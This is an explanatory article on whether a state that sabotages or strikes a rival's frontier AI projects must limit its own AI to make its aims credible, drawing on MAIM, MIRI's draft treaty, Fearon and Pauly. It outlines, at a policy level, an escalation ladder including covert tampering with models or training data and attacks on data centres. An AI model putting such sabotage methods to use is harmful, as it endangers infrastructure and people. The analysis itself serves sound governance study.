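# Reciprocal self-restraint by a state that coerces a rival's AI development

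## What does it mean for a coercing state to restrain its own AI?

Reciprocal self-restraint means that a state which coerces a rival into slowing its AI development accepts matching limits on its own. It concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. In recent years researchers have begun to write about governments threatening, sabotaging or bombing one another's frontier projects. A government that did this would probably say it wanted only to remove a danger. To decide whether to believe that, its rival would look at what the coercing state's own laboratories did next.

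### The lead after an attack

Suppose two states, A and B, are ahead of everyone else in AI. A disables B's largest training cluster, which holds most of the chips B needs to build new models. A announces that B's project had become dangerous and that it wanted only to stop that project, not to hold B back. Meanwhile, A's own laboratories continue to train new models.

Before the attack, A led by 6 months, meaning that B would have needed 6 months at its usual pace to reach A's level. The attack delayed B by 12 months. If both states otherwise advance at the same constant rate, A's lead a year later depends only on what A does during that year.

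| A's conduct while B loses 12 months | Progress A makes | A's lead afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continues at full speed | 12 months | 18 months |
| Works at half speed | 6 months | 12 months |
| Halts | none | 6 months |

A's new lead is its old lead plus the progress it makes while B is stopped, or 6 + 12*r* months, where *r* is A's speed as a fraction of normal.

The top row is consistent with two different aims, which makes the attacker's intentions hard for B to judge. An attacker that wanted only to remove a specific danger, without gaining lasting superiority, would end the year 18 months ahead if it carried on with its own work. So would an attacker seeking dominance, meaning a lead large enough to dictate terms. In both cases B sees the same attack, hears the same statement and faces the same tripled lead.

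A full halt by A only cancels what A gained from the attack, so A keeps its original 6-month lead over B. The halt still sets A back if anyone else is in the race, since a third state that worked through the year would gain 12 months on both A and B.

The result here depends heavily on the assumptions that rates are constant and that everyone knows how far the attack set B back. Say A believes B lost 6 months and halts for 6, but the true loss is 12. A's lead still doubles, to 12 months, and A may sincerely think it has behaved fairly. Disagreement on this scale is realistic. After Ukrainian drones hit several Russian data centres in October 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) cited a Russian newspaper's report that full repairs could take up to six months. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years, according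 to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

A lead of 18 months could also be worth far more than three times as much as a lead of 6. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They calculate that even a tenfold speedup would pack a decade of AI development into one year. If A reaches that stage while B is still rebuilding, each further month of delay at that speed would put B another ten months behind, measured at the old pace. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the first mover's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely, and that a much more powerful AI in a rival's hands would threaten a state's survival even if the rival kept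 it under control. On the other hand, if progress slows near the frontier, or if B can easily copy A's work, the extra 12 months of lead would shrink on their own. B does not know which of these will happen, and it has reason to plan for the worse case.

### Compute and the means of coercion

One attack can set a state back a year because frontier AI depends on a great deal of compute, the chips and processing power that train and run AI systems, and because developers concentrate it at large sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and the largest sites have far more. By the estimates in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Project Rainier, the Indiana data centre that serves the AI company Anthropic, has the equivalent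 of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* treats such buildings as an especially vulnerable point in the AI industry because they are big, immobile and slow to replace.

Bombing is only one of the ways to exploit this dependence. At the mild end, a state can use export controls to keep advanced chips from a rival. Beyond that, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly hostile acts:

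- espionage, which does no damage but tells the attacker what to hit;
- covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run;
- open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants;
- physical strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary;
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

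The paper uses this ladder as the basis for a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

Where an act falls on the escalation ladder affects how much explaining the attacker, A, has to do. If A fires a missile at B, it has to explain why the same day. If A sabotages a training run and B takes the failure for bad luck, A doesn't have to explain its aims. But if B later traces the fault to A, A has to account for both the sabotage and hiding it.

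A coercing state usually wants its target to do something or stop doing something, and to achieve this it needs both a threat and an assurance. A threat is a statement of what the state will do if the target refuses, such as disabling a cluster again if the target rebuilds it. An assurance is a promise not to punish or exploit the target if it complies. Without a believable assurance, the target has little reason to give in, because it expects to lose either way. Steps that make the threat more credible can also make the assurance less credible, a problem the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

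### Two things the attacker could hold back

"Restraint" can refer to A's conduct towards B or to A's own capability, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Restraint in conduct means that A does not punish a target that complies. If B abandons the project, A does not attack again, leaves B's ordinary commercial data centres alone, and perhaps lifts any sanctions it imposed. A could keep all of these promises and still end the year 18 months ahead of B, because none of them restricts A's own laboratories.

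Restraint in capability means that A limits what it builds. It might halt or slow its largest training runs for the year that B has lost. A can do this without the other sort of restraint, since it could stop all frontier work at home and still bomb B a second time.

Reciprocal self-restraint means that the coercing state, A, limits its own AI capabilities. An assurance that covers only A's conduct leaves out much of what its rival, B, fears. Even if B is sure that A won't attack again, it can worry about what A will be able to demand two years later with a large lead in AI.

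Barnett and Scher's paper covers restraints on both conduct and capability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. In one of their scenarios, "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI development slow by threatening one another's projects, with or without actual attacks. Barnett and Scher suggest that credible non-aggression, which is a restraint on conduct, or sharing the benefits of AI might lead from there to a verified agreement. The agreement they hope for, which they call a Halt, would limit capability through a worldwide moratorium on building and deploying frontier systems until there is good reason to think that work can safely resume. Reciprocal self-restraint by a coercing state is much narrower than a Halt. It binds the attacker because of what the attacker has done, and need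 not last longer or reach further than the limits on the target.

A's self-restraint also differs from a slowdown that B forces on A. If B can hit A's clusters in return, A may stop training because it has no choice, and B learns little about what A wanted. It also differs from the voluntary moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues reject. They call reciprocal restraint under a moratorium "implausible", arguing that militaries want the hazardous capabilities it would give up and that each side would carry on for fear of the other's secret work. They add that states will break such treaties "without the threat of force". A already uses force against B, but nobody is forcing A. Their doubts therefore still apply to A, whose military wants the same capabilities and whose secret work B still has to fear.

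### The claim in two parts

The claim that an attacker must restrain itself in order to be believed contains two separate claims, and they could turn out differently.

One claim is that self-restraint is necessary because, unless the coercing state (A) accepts matching limits on its own frontier AI, its rival (B) will not believe that A's aims are limited. This is a strong claim, since a single good alternative would refute it. A might persuade B by letting outside experts examine the evidence that B's project was dangerous, or by giving B a share in what A's own systems produce. B might also judge that a longer lead for A would not be worth much. The claim also doesn't apply to an attacker with no frontier AI of its own, because it has nothing to halt.

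The other is that self-restraint is sufficient, meaning that B will believe A if A accepts matching limits. This is doubtful because A could train in secret. It could also halt training for the year but keep buying chips, so that its lead in models stays at 6 months while its capacity to extend that lead grows. Or it could halt sincerely and then find, once B is weak, that it gains more by breaking its word. Political scientists call this last case a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a promise believable because it will later gain from breaking it.

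Both claims are about belief, which is different from compliance. B may give up its project because it fears a second attack, while still assuming the worst about A's motives. B may also accept that A meant well and rebuild anyway, because it thinks A was wrong about the danger. Belief also comes in degrees. Self-restraint might make it noticeably more plausible to B that A's aims are limited, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient to convince B, and that would still be useful for a government to know when deciding whether to offer it.

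### What has actually happened

The case of A and B is hypothetical. As of mid-November 2026, nobody has publicly shown that any state has struck or sabotaged a rival's frontier AI to slow it. This is good evidence that no strikes have taken place, since a burning data centre is hard to hide. It is weaker evidence that no sabotage has taken place, because the outcome of a training run is difficult to predict even when nothing is wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this helps conceal many cyberattacks.

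The real events closest to this scenario are Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026. On 23 September, a Russian attack had damaged a data centre in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres, one that Sberbank was still building, and one that serves the social network VKontakte. Yandex, a technology company, and Sberbank, a bank, are Russia's leading AI developers. According to The Moscow Times, the sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's supercomputers, and Yandex has not said whether the machines were damaged.

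Observers disagree about what the strikes were for. A Reuters report of 14 October, KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, said they appeared to target Russia's plans to match American and Chinese AI. Politico, as relayed in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, thought they were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. In UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded*, President Zelensky said Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks on its own data centres. He did not mention AI, and added that he could not disclose all the details. A president's public explanation of an attack therefore may not settle its purpose for outsiders.

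The strikes are a poor test of reciprocal self-restraint. Russia is behind the frontier, by up to nine months according to Sberbank and by three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Ukraine has no frontier programme, so it could not have offered to halt one. The restraint that broke down was in choosing targets, not in developing AI. A pro-war Russian blogger said both countries had treated data centres as an informal red line until Moscow crossed it, The Kyiv Independent reported.

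Iran's attacks in the Gulf have the same limits as evidence. On 1 March 2026 its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. According to The News' *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*, the stated reason was that the sites supported enemy intelligence activities. Iran later threatened the Stargate campus, a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates. This threat came closer to targeting frontier compute, but Iran made it during a war with the United States, after listing American technology firms as possible military targets alongside arms makers such as Boeing. Iran had not struck the campus when Help Net Security described the episode in June. Like Ukraine, Iran had no frontier AI of its own to limit.

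Some states that had a dangerous technology have considered using force to keep it from others, but that technology was nuclear, not AI. In the early 1960s the United States, which already had a large nuclear arsenal, seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall.

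## What do the mutual-deterrence proposals ask of the attacker?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They think powerful states will threaten such attacks anyway once a rival's project seems to endanger their survival, and they suggest ways to keep the resulting standoff stable. Their proposal, MAIM, is therefore partly a forecast of how rivals will treat an attacker and partly advice on how the attacker should behave. In its simplest form, MAIM does not require the attacker to promise anything about its own AI. The attacker only has to expect, like any other state, that a rival will disable its project if that rival judges the risk unacceptable.

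Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter fully automated AI research. They see it as the likely route to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Short of that, they want states to compete. They urge governments to make advanced chips at home, build more drones and use AI throughout their armed forces and economies. They write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress".

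In the earlier example, A leads B by 6 months and then sets B back 12 months. If A attacked because B was about to hand its research over to AI systems, A could keep training frontier models with human researchers and never cross the line it had enforced against B. It would still end the year 18 months ahead.

However, B might also object to the size of A's lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", though they do not say how many months make a disadvantage large. By that test, A's lead can itself justify sabotage, whatever methods A uses, and tripling its lead gave B a reason to strike back. Whether MAIM requires A to slow down after an attack therefore depends on which test B applies, and A may not learn which until B acts.

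### What a more stable version would add

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose ways to stabilise the standoff, several of which concern how states attack. They say rivals should agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and should build large data centres far from cities. These steps would make sabotage less dangerous for bystanders, but A could follow all of them and still train at full speed.

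The proposals also ask states not to protect their largest AI projects too well. Burying a data centre deep underground could, on the proposals' estimate, take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even a rumour of such a project might convince a rival that its owner was preparing to race. The proposals therefore favour formal understandings against it, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed open to the other's attack. This would be a real concession by A, which would have to leave its own clusters within B's reach, but it would not limit what A trained there.

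Inspections would come closer to limiting that. Under the proposal, a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to a rival's sites and learn which ones house a dangerous project and which only serve consumers. The proposal describes the access as mutual, like the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. The chapter on deterrence also mentions "joint off-switches", in a single phrase. If these worked as the name suggests, A would give B some control over whether A's chips ran, a larger concession than anything else in the proposal.

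*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the standoff end once states have grown rich from AI and are on better terms. They would then let automated research go ahead slowly, under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about three chances in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the paper suggests that AI developers stay near that figure. An attacker that accepted this ending would give up the chance to reach superintelligence alone, but could still reach it under the shared arrangement.

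### Who is coercing whom?

Because the simplest version of MAIM requires so little of the attacker, critics have questioned whether its threats are defensive at all. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, described the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that this phrase mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence, which could count as an act of war, and that a state threatening such a project is only trying to keep some balance of power.

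The reply is persuasive if B is bidding for dominance and A is not, but much weaker if A was already ahead and keeps building. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a state that sets out to win an AI race avoids anything that would slow its own frontier work and tries to slow its competitors. A state that sabotages its nearest rival and accepts no limit at home is doing both. Hendrycks and Khoja do not make self-restraint a condition of legitimate sabotage, but their argument seems to need something like it, because otherwise A's own project could be the bid for dominance that they condemn.

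A cannot easily escape this by promising to behave well. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and B has the same reason to discount A's assurances. They also liken MAIM to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. The United States kept its own large nuclear arsenal, so the comparison supports using force against a dangerous project but gives no example of an attacker accepting the limit it enforced.

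Rehman and colleagues raise a more practical problem, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. B loses its AI programme whether it halts to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on, since the sabotage could fail. To change B's mind, A has to make defiance more painful or compliance less damaging. Matching B's restraint is one way to make compliance less damaging, since B would then fall no further behind.

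Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be tied to especially risky methods, such as fully automated research, so B could comply by choosing a safer route and keep most of its programme. If B defies the threat, it must spend heavily on protecting its sites, which leaves less for research. This answer is reasonable when A threatens one method, but it doesn't help once A has destroyed the cluster that B would also have used for its safer work.

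Some RAND researchers have since suggested other approaches. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want more resilience without disrupting American progress.

### Restraint under threat and restraint by commitment

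Hendrycks and his co-authors dismissed reciprocal restraint under a voluntary moratorium as implausible, yet they expect MAIM to restrain both sides. These views are consistent because the moratorium relies on A keeping its agreement, while MAIM relies on A expecting B to sabotage its project.

The difference may not affect the size of A's lead. If A works at full speed and B's sabotage delays it by 6 months, A ends 12 months ahead, just as it would if it had chosen to work at half speed. But if only sabotage has slowed A, it will return to full speed as soon as B can no longer reach A's clusters.

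A simple game shows what each kind of restraint depends on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to set out the case for racing, which they later reject. Each state either races or holds back, and each pair in the table gives the outcome's value to state A, then to state B. Only the ranking of the numbers matters to their argument.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
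| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't race and 2 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced.

Suppose the game also includes sabotage by B, which lowers A's payoff by *s* whenever A races. If B holds back, A gets 4 − *s* from racing and 3 from holding back, so it holds back when *s* is greater than 1. If B races, A gets 2 − *s* from racing and 0 from holding back, so it holds back only when *s* is greater than 2. B also has to notice that A is racing. If it notices with probability *p*, A's expected loss is *p* × *s*, so if B notices only half the time, its sabotage must be twice as damaging to have the same effect.

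MAIM in its simplest form relies entirely on *p* and *s*, and both are uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China are both likely to fail at observing each other's frontier AI, so each could miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project. As for *s*, B's missiles and hackers do not depend on its training cluster, so they would survive an attack on it, but they might not stay effective. Hendrycks and colleagues think that advanced AI could produce missile defences that stop an enemy's return strike, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expects the first state with superintelligence to gain better cyber defence, among other advantages. A long lead for A could therefore weaken the threat that restrains it.

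A bare promise does not depend on B's strength, but it does not change the payoffs in the table, so A still gains by racing while B holds back.

The measures that they add to MAIM combine the two. A raises *p* by admitting inspectors, and keeps *s* high by leaving its clusters unprotected or sharing an off-switch. In each case, A accepts a commitment that helps keep B's threat effective. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same distinction when they separate minimal forms of MAIM, which need no new treaties, from more stable forms, which include verification and enforcement. They expect states to move toward the more stable forms because mutual threat gives each state a reason to want more transparency.

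That path is plausible between equals but less so after a successful attack. A accepted inspectors because it feared what B might do without them, and if A is now much stronger, it can refuse. The more stable version of MAIM therefore works best if A accepts its limits before it attacks anyone.

### Limits agreed before any attack

A proposal with that order predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI. If a country outside the agreement broke the limit, he wrote, the agreement's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under his proposal, a state that bombs a data centre has already given up frontier development itself. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the source of the quotation, treats the proposal as a forerunner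 of MAIM.

MIRI also reads this kind of restraint into MAIM. Its essay describes a regime that "includes limiting AI development domestically" and uses the threat of sabotage to make rivals do the same. This goes further than Hendrycks and his co-authors, who present each side's restraint as a response to danger and give the coercing state no separate duty. But it is a fair account of the result if deterrence works in both directions. MIRI analyses only the case in which each government threatens and fears the other, and sets aside regimes that begin with one side doing all the threatening.

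MIRI doubts that MAIM would hold even in the symmetrical case. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to gain inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can only make a credible threat if it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to tell. A state could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look much more like blackmail than self-defence.

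MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers who discover tampering with a model can restore an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay's author had seen a small number of tabletop exercises, in which American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects and both sides kept developing AI at a slower pace. If real attacks went the same way, A would have to keep attacking to hold B back, and each new attack would make it harder for A to claim that it wanted to remove one specific danger.

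The essay's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, so that states respond to something easier to see than automated research, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in large data centres. This would probably require more of the attacker. A state loses little by forbidding fully automated research if its own laboratories have not reached that stage. If the line is a certain quantity of compute, the leading state has probably crossed it already, and would have to shrink its own programme or openly exempt itself to enforce the line on others. MIRI accepts that an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and suggests research into regimes that pair threats with inducements and credible assurances that states will share those benefits.

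### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty text that sets such limits in numbers. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would all stop advancing towards superintelligence. The limits are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations in a computation, and the researchers describe the numbers as best guesses.

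- No member may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, members may train without approval.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must stay in a monitored facility.

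Developers had already exceeded the draft's main limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the draft would allow. The cap on unmonitored chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be practical. Sixteen H100s running constantly at their rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach 10^22 in a little over a week, so developers could still use small clusters to hide runs that are supposed to have the inspectors' approval.

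Members would also have to stop research that makes AI more capable or reduces the compute needed to train it. One estimate cited in the proposal is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, under a limit on compute alone, a state could after four years use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 81 times as much at the start.

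These rules would bind the United States and China like everyone else, and the paper openly says that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". In the paper's view, the plan has to cover other countries too. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused. In the example of A and B, a working agreement would hold A's lead at roughly six months rather than remove it, because members may keep using the models they already have. A state that had trained a very large model before the agreement could keep it, while states without one could no longer train its equal.

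Countries that stay out could not get large numbers of AI chips. If there were credible evidence that one of them, or a cheating member, was working towards superintelligence, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, they are a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the target verifiably gives up the chips, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.

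This is the fullest set of duties that any of these proposals places on an attacker. The attacker has already accepted the training limits it enforces, and it must keep its aims limited when it acts. A non-member under attack might still object that it never agreed to the limits and had no say in setting them. Nor has it promised, as the other members have, not to retaliate for a measured Protective Action.

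The duties are harder to enforce on the two leading states. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, approves surprise inspections of suspected sites, decides whether a member has broken the agreement, and reviews each Protective Action afterwards. Article III of the draft requires consensus for the council's decisions, with no exception for a member under suspicion. Each of the two states could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that its own strike was disproportionate.

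Each leading state would still have its own intelligence agencies, which the draft gives an explicit role, and could take Protective Actions against the other without the council's permission. If one of them cheated, the other would have much the same remedy as under MAIM. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. For governments that want something stronger, Scher and colleagues also suggest mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

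They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. MAIM needs less goodwill to start, and it requires correspondingly less of the attacker.

| Proposal | Limit on the attacker's own AI | Who checks it | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAIM, simplest form (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No bid for dominance, above all no fully automated AI research; other frontier work continues | Rival states, by espionage | Any rival may sabotage the project |
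| MAIM with added agreements (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The same, and no heavy fortification of data centres; later, automated research only under joint supervision | Rival states, by espionage and mutual inspection | Sabotage, or use of a joint off-switch |
| Earlier red lines (MIRI) | A limit on both sides at an earlier stage, such as chip production or concentrated compute | Rival states, which could see these activities more easily | Action to deny the rival the chips or compute; details left open |
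| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | No training run above 10^24 FLOP and no research that advances frontier AI | A joint technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and national intelligence agencies | Consultation, extra monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions; Protective Actions as a last resort |

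## When would self-restraint make limited aims believable?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance. A gunman who warns, "One more step and I shoot," must also convey, "And if you stop I won't." In their 2021 article *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that later scholars studied threats at length but largely neglected assurances.

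Schelling thought a promise of restraint was harder to make believable when a state demands a change. If a state only forbids its enemy to cross a border, it can show that it will leave the enemy alone by staying on its own side. But if it orders the enemy back a mile, it has to convince the enemy that it won't then order a second mile, which is hard without a long record of keeping its word. A faces this problem because it wants B to abandon a project already under way, and it cannot show in advance that it won't target B's chip factories next.

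A's later actions can also make B stop believing the promise. In October 1950, during the Korean War, American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's view that the advance convinced Mao Zedong of America's aggressive intent and led him to dismiss its later promises of restraint. B may draw the same conclusion about A if A continues its training runs.

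A does not always need B's trust. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus find that assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A's threat alone may be enough if B would rather lose its AI programme than fight, no matter how A uses its lead. Self-restraint matters more when B fears A's lead so much that it would strike back.

### A promise that A will want to break

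B could be that afraid without doubting A's motives. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, reasoned that because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach it. To get a better deal, they may conceal their strength or determination. Or they may face a commitment problem, because nobody can make them keep to the settlement. In Fearon's account, a commitment problem can arise even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly.

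He used the idea to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival because the rival is growing stronger. In each period of his model, a rising state, A, proposes how to divide a prize, and its rival, B, either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 per period and each period counts for 90% of the one before, so holding it forever is worth 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.5, but its growing lead will raise that to 0.8 next period and keep it there. Fighting would reduce B's payoff by 1.

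- If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning 10 and pays 1, so it expects 4.
- If B waits a period and then fights, it can expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. A can therefore demand nine tenths of the prize from then on, because the remaining tenth is also worth 1 to B.
- The most that A can offer B for keeping the peace today is the whole prize for one period, worth 1. The later tenths add 0.9, which makes 1.9.

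B fights because fighting gives it 4, more than the 1.9 it would get otherwise. Yet a permanent even split would have given each side 5, and both would prefer that to war. A would gladly promise that split today, but B knows that A will want to break the promise next period.

A limit on A's power can prevent war when A's promise cannot. If A's chance of victory stayed at 0.5, A could demand only 0.6 of the prize, leaving B a share worth 4, the same as B would get from war. A's chance can also rise slightly without causing war. If it is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later, and A's later demand falls short of the whole prize, B fights when *d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *c*(1 − *d*)², where *d* is the weight on the next period and *c* is B's cost of war. With these numbers, B keeps the peace if A's chance rises no higher than about 0.57.

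B also cannot count on punishing a broken promise afterwards. When two states could each gain greatly by striking first, Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not build trust between them, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to retaliate. B faces the same problem if A's lead in AI could become permanent.

### How much would a lead in AI be worth?

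Fearon assumed the jump from 0.5 to 0.8, and he doubts that AI would bring such a jump against a nuclear-armed state. He made the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean anything from today's models to superintelligence.

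A could escape the threat of nuclear retaliation only by destroying B's weapons in a surprise attack or stopping nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If A's missile defences improved, B could hide small bombs in A's territory in advance. Fearon thinks North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

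If Fearon is right, A's 18-month lead would not let it dictate terms to a nuclear-armed B on matters of survival, and A would need to give up less to reassure B. The argument does not apply to a target without nuclear weapons, and it may not hold for lesser stakes. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize some territory, and gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also does not claim to have an answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, though he finds that prospect fanciful.

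B's leaders may not share his confidence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's 1995 theory to argue that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, a more alarming conclusion than Fearon's own. The main question is how much military value a lead in AI would have, and nobody has yet observed a lead of that kind.

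### The assurance dilemma

Strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, according to Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He blames the assurance dilemma, which he set out in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024). In this dilemma, steps that strengthen a threat can leave targets expecting punishment even if they comply. He developed the theory from efforts to stop nuclear programmes, including Iran's.

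A would face the dilemma at every stage of a campaign against B's AI. If A maps B's data centres and places agents inside them, B has more reason to think that a second attack would succeed, but also more reason to fear one after complying. Training a better hacking model strengthens A's means of sabotage, but it also extends the lead that A says it does not want.

Ordinary reassurance would not solve the problem. In the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly distinguishes reassurance, which makes states seem less threatening to each other, from the assurance that goes with coercion. A has to sound both dangerous and restrained. It can't tell B that it means no harm, because it does mean to harm B if B refuses.

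Cebul and colleagues trace much of this difficulty to power. A stronger state expects to win more easily, which makes its threats more believable but also leaves less to stop it from making further demands, so its promises are harder to believe. They argue that a reputation for restraint, earned by leaving compliant targets alone in the past, can partly restore the credibility of those promises without weakening the threat.

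They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played a policy adviser in an imagined 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened "active measures" if it did not. The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

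Respondents then used five-point scales to rate how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

| Change in the scenario | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's promise | Will to resist |
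| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China is the stronger power | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | −0.005 (no clear effect) | +0.34 | −0.29 |

The results fit the theory. Power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable without affecting belief in the threat. That record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. But the effects were modest, and China's record alone explained only about 2% of the variation in how much people believed its promise.

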